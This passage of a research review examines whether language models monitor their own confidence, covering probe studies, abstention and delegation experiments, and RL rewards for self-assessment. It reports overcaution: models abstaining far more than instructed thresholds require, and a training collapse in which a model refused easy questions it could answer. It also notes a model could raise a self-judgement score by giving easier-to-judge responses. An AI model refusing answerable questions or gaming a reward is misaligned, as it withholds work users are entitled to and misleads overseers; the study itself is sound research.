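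An earlier study, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), found a similar pattern in longer answers from models with 70 billion parameters. It trained some probes to predict how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, and others to predict whether the answers were right. On unfamiliar tasks, the probes that predicted variation detected errors better, even though they were trained without information about which answers were right.

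### Errors a model makes every time

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can't detect some confident errors from the inside. Other experiments indicate that errors a model makes every time are hard, but not always impossible, to detect.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question and picked out errors that the model repeated in all 15. Agreement among the samples did not reliably separate these errors from right answers, almost by definition, since the errors were chosen for their consistency. Its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. But probes that read the model's activations after it had answered scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they were trained on a different dataset. The activations therefore contained some information about these errors, although the probes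 had the advantage of being trained specifically on such errors.

Adding activations from a second model raised the probes' scores on familiar data to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because different models rarely repeat the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models.

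In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) attribute some confident errors to learned associations. A strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago, for example, helps a model say correctly that he studied there, but may also lead it to say that he was born there. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on an association with that name.

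In Llama-3-8B, the detection methods tested separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that didn't depend on such an association. Refusal training also worked less well on these errors. The model learned to refuse only 33% of the questions that led to them, compared with 82% of the questions that led to the other kind.

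Only about 16% of Llama's errors involved a strong association, but these errors were most common for well-known subjects. A model that had learned to be less confident about obscure names would miss them too.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Yax and colleagues used supervised training, in which the program supplied the correct value for every prediction. Under a Brier reward, such as RLCR's, the model learns only whether each sampled answer was right. If a model's accuracy on a question is *a* and it states a confidence of *q*, then the average Brier score is

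average of (*q* − outcome)² = (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the best confidence is the same under both kinds of training. In either case, a model that can't distinguish the 20 confident errors from equally consistent right answers does best by giving them all the same confidence.

For some models, even the average training update is the same. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) considers a model that directly outputs a probability *p* for each of a fixed set of options. Training samples one option and gives a reward of *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected update is

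Σ *p*(*c* − *p*) ∇ln *p* = Σ (*c* − *p*) ∇*p* = −½ ∇ Σ (*p* − *c*)²

where the sums run over the options and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the model's weights change. This is half the update that would come from reducing the Brier score directly. *SanSi* (2026) compared a closely related reward with supervised training in three pairs of runs. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in each pair, and reinforcement learning gave a slightly lower ECE every time.

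The equivalence doesn't cover RLCR, where the model writes its confidence as text after its reasoning and answer. RLCR's results on unfamiliar datasets suggest a difference, because the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question. A model that tracked its own consistency would have lowered its confidence in them.

Finding out whether consistency tracking comes first under reinforcement learning would also take a new experiment. The later stage, in which models learned how often they answered each question correctly, may depend on receiving exact accuracy figures and on seeing the same academic and medical questions eight times. Reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong outcomes from sampled answers, which are much noisier than exact accuracy figures.

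RLCR also changes the answers while it trains the confidence, whereas the answers being predicted in the experiment by Yax and colleagues stayed fixed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest expected reward can concentrate a model's probability on single outputs. If a model came to give the same answer to a given question nearly every time, consistency would no longer help it identify errors.

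That separation may also have helped their models track accuracy. The training target is the probability of the *correct* option, so it contains information about which option is correct. The added weights could have learned some arithmetic that the original model couldn't do, and used it to predict the original model's mistakes. In RLCR, the same network gives both the answer and the confidence, so learning the arithmetic would tend to correct the answer too.

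For a direct test, researchers could sample an RLCR model many times on each unfamiliar question. Among the questions where it gives the same answer every time, they could then compare its stated confidence when that answer is wrong with its stated confidence when it is right.

### Predicting one's own success, or any model's

A model could also predict its success from a general sense of which questions are hard. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models' judgements of their own ability contain information specific to the model making them. It tested 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on six sets of questions. Before attempting a question, each model gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer correctly.

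The researchers began with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why many measurements vary together. Ordinary correlations would have understated how much the models agreed. Suppose one model says yes to 80 questions out of 100, and another says yes to 50 of those 80 and no others. Their judgements have a correlation of only 0.5, even though both models may rank the questions in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for saying yes.

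Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each judgement comes from a hidden, normally distributed rating, and that a model outputs yes when the rating is above that model's own cutoff. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden ratings, which is 1 in this example.

A single factor accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden ratings on factual questions from SQuAD, asked without the accompanying Wikipedia passages, and 48% on MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. The models seemed to agree substantially on which questions were difficult and to differ mainly in their cutoffs. The judgements about mathematics and scientific programming violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

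The remaining variation could still contain self-knowledge, so they also compared models in pairs. If model A says yes to a question and model B says no, A should do better on it if each model knows its own abilities. Across many questions, the strength of this pattern depends on

(A's confidence with A's success) + (B's confidence with B's success) − (A's confidence with B's success) − (B's confidence with A's success)

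where each bracket measures how strongly the two vary together. If each model's confidence predicts the other's success as well as its own, the terms cancel.

On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the average was close to zero, at 0.037 for SQuAD and 0.025 for a set of olympiad mathematics problems. This small signal disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A weaker model that says "no" more often can produce a positive score even if its answers carry no information about individual questions.

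One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that didn't depend on differences in accuracy. The signal came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for extended reasoning. Models with this training had often started solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they were looking for an ability to judge a problem without attempting it.

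Shared difficulty can produce these results even when a model assesses itself fairly well. Suppose two models both get 50 easy questions right and 30 hard ones wrong, and each gets a different ten of the other 20 right. If the first model predicts success on the easy questions, failure on the hard ones and picks at random on the rest, its predictions will match its own results on about 90 questions and the other model's results on about 90 too. If it had perfect self-knowledge, its predictions would match its own results on all 100 questions and the other model's on 80. Only the 20 questions on which the models differ can show whether a model has any information specific to itself.

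The study used a single yes or no per question, which leaves out differences in degree and may hide a weak signal. It also didn't train the models on their own successes and failures, so its results don't show whether such training could add model-specific knowledge.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did train models on such outcomes, using supervised learning. Llama3-70B learned to predict whether it would answer a question correctly and was right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. The comparison alone is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge.

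They also found that a small model trained on the records of eight models predicted Llama3.1-8B's successes better (AUROC 0.89) than one trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record (0.86). Much of what a model learns about its own success therefore seems to apply to other models too.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where models differ. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or another model's, before either had answered. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models had the same result on about 80% of the factual questions, so the other model's activations worked nearly as well.

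On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's activations did, usually by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that this one will fail, which puts the probe reading the other model at a disadvantage. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The advantage on factual questions also grew in deeper layers, as it would if it came from what each model could recall.

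Models may thus contain a little information about their own factual knowledge that another model lacks. A probe can find this information even if the model doesn't use it. The most relevant evidence for models trained by reinforcement learning is still the experiment by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, in which Qwen models' decisions to delegate programming problems tracked their own success more closely than OLMoE's success.

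### Whether tracking consistency is self-monitoring

The concentration of a model's answers across repeated attempts is a property of that model. On the same question, one model may give the same answer every time while another divides its answers among three options. A process that detected this concentration and used it in a report would meet the definition of self-monitoring given earlier. It would also work on any subject, which fits how consistency tracking transferred.

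Yax and colleagues call it a form of first-person metacognition. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could learn a model's record on familiar topics from the same examples.

They also tested whether the probe was just picking up the probabilities of the answers the network was about to produce. When they retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network, confidence still followed consistency on the medical questions, with a correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3.5-9B. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but this difference almost disappeared. Information about how much the answers will vary is therefore available well before the final layer.

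A process can count as self-monitoring even if it misses confident errors. A person who firmly believes something false and says they are sure correctly describes their own state. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Similarly, the monkey that judged boxes without immediate feedback declined those near its own switching point, even though that point was in the wrong place.

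One objection is that the network making the predictions could no longer answer questions. It was predicting the answers of the original model, from which it had inherited most of its weights, and the original model didn't use the predictions. The experiment shows that training can extract information about consistency, but not that a model uses this information when it answers or abstains.

The predictions might also come from features of the question. Most models will probably split their answers among four options that look alike, so a network could learn to predict consistency from the options alone. This ability would also transfer to new subjects. Researchers could test this explanation by training a different model to predict the same consistency scores. If it did equally well, the original result would be poor evidence that a model detects its own state.

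Carruthers's objection to the animal experiments also applies to language models. A model that assigns 97% probability to one option has a strong tendency to choose it, and its confidence could rise with the strength of that tendency without the model representing anything about its own knowledge. The definition of self-monitoring used here doesn't require such a representation, but many people would take the word "metacognition" to imply one.

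*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that they would then choose whether to give the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, ratings on a scale of verbal labels predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options, which is closer to consistency, mostly predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

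The stated confidence thus predicted what the model would do next, as self-monitoring would require. After Kumaran removed the part it shared with the option probabilities, the remainder still predicted the model's choice, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

Consistency is more useful than that, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually correct. If the model that answers also uses this signal, it seems reasonable to call this a limited form of self-monitoring, which tracks how settled an answer is. It would still be weak evidence of privileged access. When a model always gives the same wrong answer, better monitoring of its consistency would make it more confident in the error.

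## Whether internal confidence drives the decision to abstain or delegate

A signal that a probe can find is evidence of self-monitoring only if it affects what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for such an effect in four finished models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

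### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and used separate questions to rescale these probabilities so that they roughly matched its accuracy. They also showed the model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. In the second phase, the model answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers told it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

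The order of the phases matters because a model that is about to abstain may report low confidence as a by-product of that decision. Confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain can't have arisen that way.

For GPT-4o, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Hard questions could have caused both low confidence and abstention, so the researchers controlled for difficulty, measured as how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They also controlled for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question and for a numerical summary of its topic and wording. With these controls, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7, an effect roughly ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The summary of topic and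 wording kept only 23% of the variation in the original measurements, so it could have missed some cues.

| Model | Right when it had to answer (%) | Abstained when it could (%) | Right, of those it then answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 76.7 |

(The last column follows from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, its text gives slightly higher figures of 60.5% and 73.1%.)

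Abstaining improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o would have got 36% of the questions wrong if it had answered them all. It declined to answer 57% of the questions and still got nearly a third of the rest wrong. One reason is that its confidence predicted correctness only moderately well. On the test questions, the four models' option probabilities had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75.

### Changing the signal inside the model

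Confidence and abstention could be correlated because they share a cause. For example, an unfamiliar name might make the model less sure of its answer and, separately, trigger a learned habit of declining questions about obscure people. Statistical controls account only for the causes that researchers measured. An experiment that changes the model's internal state while keeping the question the same rules out every common cause in the question.

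Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering to push Gemma towards higher or lower confidence. From questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred answering. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a direction, then added this direction to or subtracted it from the model's activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

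This is good evidence that an internal state affects abstention, but it is less clear that the state is confidence. The researchers sorted questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 64% and 12% in the first group, and 29% and 27% in the second. The direction therefore runs from states where the model is close to abstaining to states where it is not, so pushing the model along it should change abstention whether or not it represents confidence. The researchers chose this method so that the direction would come from the context in which the model decides whether to abstain. A direction taken from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would give a harder test of whether confidence drives that decision.

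The same problem affects their estimate of how steering works. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift in confidence, or 71% after controlling for difficulty, and most of the rest to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in abstention's probability. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than the best answer. Their measure of the shift therefore comes close to measuring the decision it is supposed to explain.

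The steering result therefore fits the simple account of the monkeys' behaviour, in which a constant tendency to decline competes with tendencies to answer. Strengthening the tendencies to answer would make the model abstain less even if it had no representation of its own uncertainty.

The confidence that models stated in words gives some evidence of a separate assessment. It was worse than the option probabilities at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60. Yet in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for option probabilities, difficulty and the other variables. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates its answer as well as producing it, but accept that the results don't uniquely establish this. The stated ratings and the abstentions could instead both reflect a general caution about certain material, which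 would also make the ratings better at predicting abstention than at predicting errors.

Just before Gemma answered, its activations contained information about both its option probabilities and its stated confidence. The same method found no such information at the end of the question, before the options appeared. This counts against the idea that the model bases its confidence only on the question's wording, although the options could also contain cues. The later activations also contained information that predicted abstention beyond what the two confidence measures explained, and the researchers don't know what it is. It doesn't appear to be knowledge of whether the answer is right, because once they removed what the two measures captured, the remaining signal of correctness predicted abstention no better than chance.

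### Changing the instructed threshold

In the last phase, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase had almost equal effects on abstention.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer a question whenever its confidence was 80% and the threshold was lower. GPT-4o abstained on half of such questions at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma reached that point at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. The models used both their confidence and the instruction, but most were far more cautious than the instruction required.

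Gemma needed a reworded prompt to do even this. With the original wording, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The result shows only that Gemma can take a threshold into account under favourable wording.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the tests used on animals to 17 language models released in 2024 and 2025. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions, with the teammate's answers marked right or wrong and the model's own left unmarked, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy but gets no feedback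 on its own. If the teammate was right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

Ackerman had given each model the same questions in an ordinary test, so he could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right. He controlled for features such as topic, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also asked the model to estimate what share of college-educated people would know the answer, and controlled for that estimate. If a model delegated only the questions it thought most people would find hard, its earlier correctness should then no longer have predicted its choices.

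Many models did show a correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer, but it was small. It never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any of the four sets of questions, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variation left after the controls. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. The correlation between entropy and the decision reached nearly 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, accounting for about 25% of the remaining variation. The decisions may follow how strongly the model favors one answer more closely than whether that answer is right, as the trained confidence in the experiments by Yax and colleagues did on unfamiliar subjects.

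Cues to difficulty often influenced delegation at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did. Some of these cues were misleading. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers despite doing better than average on them.

Newer models generally did better, but they differed widely in their willingness to delegate. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions than they should have, and some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that was always right. A low score can therefore reflect a habit of answering as well as poor self-assessment. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

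The game meets some of the standards from the animal dispute. It requires a response the models are unlikely to have practised, and it gives them no feedback on their own answers. But in the main version, delegating is an option alongside the possible answers, so a model might delegate just because no answer is strong. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first decided whether to delegate, then saw the question again before answering. The effect was smaller but mostly remained. This version is closer to Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before it appeared, but the models could still read the question and look for signs of difficulty.

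He also tried a simpler game with the same payoffs as the +1, 0, −1 reward, in which the model could pass on a question. The models' decisions followed their general estimates of difficulty more closely in this game than in the Delegate Game. This is a reason to suspect that models trained on that reward may learn to rely on general difficulty.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell what answer it would give. He told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one.

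Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so he compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, which told the model that its response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game. The increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Random choice would give chance accuracy on questions the model had originally got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. A model picking implausible options wouldn't favour its original second choice, and a noisier one would spread its probabilities more widely across the answers. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

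What Ackerman calls self-modelling may have a simpler explanation. When told its answer was wrong, a model might weaken whichever answer is currently strongest and give the next one. That would use the model's own state without requiring it to predict what it had said. It would also explain why models changed their answers *less* often when they had been more certain, since a very strong answer would be hard to suppress. If models were predicting their own answers, the ones they were most certain of should be the easiest to avoid.

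### Signals that models fail to act on

Some studies conclude that models have useful information about their own ability but don't use it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after attempting 100 problems. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low. Claude models often wrote less on problems where they gave high ratings, while several open models wrote more. Length is an imperfect test of whether models act on their confidence, since extra reasoning doesn't help with a problem the model can't solve.

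They then built a program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings to decide whether the model should try again. If there were several attempts, another call to the model picked the best one. Accuracy across 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and combining them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost nearly twice as much.

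Much of the gain may still come from the extra attempts rather than the ratings. In a smaller comparison on 100 questions, the program got 47.0% right, compared with 45.7% when it retried questions at random with the same average number of attempts. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the ten models still answered almost every question. When the researchers decided for each model whether to answer or abstain, by applying the correct rule to its stated confidence, all ten scored better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

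Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the confidence was useful but the models did not act on it. But even with the rule applied, all ten models had negative average scores under the high penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The rule could therefore have improved their scores just by making them abstain more. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's decisions might follow an internal confidence that differs from the one it states.

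To separate the steps at which a model can fail, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the answering threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

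Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Better self-knowledge couldn't have fixed this, because the models already had the probability they needed. The models that You and colleagues tested had similar trouble weighing costs stated in the prompt.

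Moon also found some sign that the models had information about their own accuracy that they did not use when declining questions. When Moon instead chose the same number of questions to decline based on each model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, the share of declined questions that the model had answered correctly fell by about 7 percentage points. A rating collected before the model answered gave no such improvement. Moon found these comparisons fragile, partly because the models' answers changed from one prompt to another.

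### Whether training creates a signal or connects one

Rewarding accurate self-assessment might give a model a new internal signal of what it knows. It might instead teach the model to use an existing signal when deciding whether to abstain, search or delegate.

Several results from earlier experiments support the second possibility. Before any confidence training, Llama-3-8B's answer consistency already predicted its errors much better than its stated confidence did, so its reports left out useful information. Che and colleagues studied a collapse in which a model refused easy questions it could still answer, which shows that reward can change just the decision to abstain.

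Training can also add information. In the models trained by Yax and colleagues, confidence tracked consistency at first, and the models then apparently learned their own record on familiar questions. Consistency is therefore more likely to be a signal that models already have, while knowledge of success on particular kinds of question more likely comes from training, at least when that training is supervised.

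The studies of finished models can't show which part of training produced any link between confidence and abstention. The companies haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models, and may have rewarded abstention or included examples of it. A link in GPT-4o, for example, could come from such training or from learning to predict text. Ackerman suspects that later training explains some of the differences between companies' models, but those models also differ in size and data.

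Moon's models are more informative because their developers released versions from three stages of training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points between the imitation stage and the next stage, which trained on preferences between responses. Later training can therefore make a confidence signal worse. However, these were stages of general-purpose training and did not test a reward for self-assessment.

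### What a before-and-after comparison would add

Researchers could first ask an open model questions without giving it the option to abstain. They would train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer is right, then let the model abstain and steer it along the probe's direction. Next they would train one copy with a reward for accurate abstention and another with a reward for correctness only, and repeat the measurements on both with questions on subjects absent from training. The two accounts predict different results for the copy trained to abstain.

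| Measurement | Training connects an existing signal | Training creates a signal |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers | About the same as before training | Better than before training |
| Effect on abstention of steering along the original direction | Small before training, large afterwards | Small before and afterwards |

The copy trained only for correctness would show which changes come from further training of any kind. Training can also change the answers, so each probe would have to predict the current model's results, not the original's, much as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues scored their trained models against new results. A new probe might also improve because training had moved existing information to where the probe could read it, so the researchers would need to try several layers and more than one type of probe.

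Experiments would also have to vary the prompt's wording and the threshold, because a model can learn to connect confidence to its decisions only for prompts like those in training. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to two thresholds stated in the prompt. The model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't trained on, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often disagreed with the rule it was trained on.

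## Whether such training changes how models describe their own states

A model that has learned to decline the right questions, or to write an accurate confidence, also makes many other statements about itself. It may write that it is unsure, that it remembers a fact clearly or that a problem feels difficult. The hope that training in self-assessment will make such statements more trustworthy rests on an argument with three steps:

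1. The reward builds a process that monitors the model's own state.
2. The model can use this process outside the rewarded task.
3. What the model writes about its inner states comes to depend on this process.

Geiping (2026) recounts in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that in 2023 Perez and Long proposed training models on questions about themselves whose answers outsiders can check. They hoped the models' answers to other questions about themselves would become more reliable too.

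A forum comment, *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, gives a reason to think that reinforcement learning encourages introspection more than imitation does. Imitation training rewards a model for matching the answer in the text, even when the question is about the model's inner workings and the answer isn't true of that model. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for noticing that it doesn't know something and writing this in its reasoning, because that leads to a better final answer. According to the comment, though, a model might learn this only for familiar kinds of question, without gaining a general ability to examine what it knows.

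The evidence that rewarding accurate self-assessment builds a self-monitoring process is incomplete. The confidence a model is trained to report can follow how settled its answers are, and changing a model's internal state can change how often it abstains, but neither finding came from an experiment that rewarded self-assessment. Even if the reward does build such a process, the model may use it only for the kind of response that earned the reward.

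### From stating a number to comparing two questions

The smallest transfer to look for is between two ways of expressing confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested for this transfer in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it read two questions, chose the one it rated as more likely to get right, and then answered both. If both judgements use the same internal estimate, training on either task should help with the other. The animal experiments suggested the same kind of test, in which the subject must express its uncertainty through a new response.

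The training was supervised. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure, with a little noise added. If answers with 90% agreement were right only 60% of the time, for example, the target would be about 0.6. In the comparison task, the target was the question whose answers had the higher agreement.

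The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. Numeric training worked very well on new questions of the same kinds. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on the mathematics questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

The table shows how GPT-4.1-mini did on three subjects absent from training: common misconceptions, medicine and law. The first column of results is the AUROC of its stated confidence. The others show how often, given two questions, it chose the one with more consistent answers, and how often it chose the one it got right when it got only one right. Chance is 0.5 in every column.

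| Training | Stated confidence: misconceptions / medicine / law | Chose the more consistent: misconceptions / medicine / law | Chose the one it got right: misconceptions / medicine / law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Stating a number | 0.73 / 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 / 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.80 / 0.66 |
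| Both | 0.76 / 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.78 / 0.73 |

Training on numbers improved the stated confidence on all three subjects, although calibration got worse on the misconceptions. It didn't help the model choose the question with more consistent answers, and training on comparisons didn't improve the stated confidence. The results in the last column are less clear. Training on numbers seems to have helped with medicine and law, but Steyvers and colleagues found no reliable change overall on that measure, which is noisy because it uses only some of the pairs.

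They conclude that the model learned the two tasks as separate routines. One internal estimate may instead serve both tasks, and training may have strengthened only its connection to one kind of response. Either way, most of the improvement was in the kind of response the model had practised.

Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence more than numeric training alone did, and made it better at choosing the question with more consistent answers. Llama's stated confidence also improved, but it was slightly worse at choosing between questions than after comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69). Practising several kinds of report can therefore help, but it doesn't reliably produce a shared ability. Since practice at stating a number doesn't reliably improve a choice between two questions, there is little reason to assume it will improve what a model says about itself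 in open conversation. Training with a reward might transfer more widely than this supervised training did, but the experiment didn't test that.

Models without special training show similarly uneven results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict, for example, a particular word of their own response or the choice they would make after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. But models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on another, so there is little sign that a single ability underlies them all.

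### Rewarding a match with the model's own uncertainty

RLCR compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares it mainly with the model's internal uncertainty, estimated from how consistent its answers are across repeated samples. Under this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should report near-certainty. This is closer to honest self-description than RLCR's standard, because it measures how well the model reports its own state.

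In their method, the model writes a confidence after each sentence of its response. The reward depends mainly on how well these numbers match its internal uncertainty, with further rewards for right answers, calibration against the facts and correct formatting. In a separate prompt, the program also asks the model how many of its confidences match, and compares its estimate with the true share:

accuracy of the self-judgement = 1 − (estimated share − true share)²

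A confidence counts as a match if it is within 0.1 of the internal value. When a response does better than its group's average at matching, the program multiplies the matching part of its advantage by 1 plus the accuracy of the self-judgement.

Suppose 80% of the confidences in such a response match. If the model estimates 80%, its self-judgement has an accuracy of 1 and this part of the advantage is multiplied by 2. If it estimates 30%, the accuracy is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75, so even a poor self-judgement lowers the multiplier only slightly. Training also reinforces the response rather than the separate self-judgement, so it favours responses that the model judged accurately but doesn't directly teach it to judge.

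Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They scored how well the models' numbers matched their consistency, from 0 to 1 (perfect). Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after training without the self-judgement and 0.84 after training with it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83 under the same conditions. Training with the self-judgement therefore made the numbers much better reports of consistency, even on subjects absent from training.

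The evidence that the models also became better at judging themselves is weaker. Their self-judgements became more accurate during training, but this could happen even if their judgement didn't improve. A model that always estimated 90% would have an accuracy of 0.84 when the true share was 50%, and almost 1 when training had raised the true share to 85%. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment of this kind isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

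They also rewarded accurate self-judgements directly, without the reward for matching. Llama's score for matching still rose to 0.71, but the share of questions it got right fell from 31% to 21%. The higher score may not be evidence of transfer from judging a response to reporting its uncertainty, because a model can also make its self-judgements more accurate by giving responses whose uncertainty is easier to judge.

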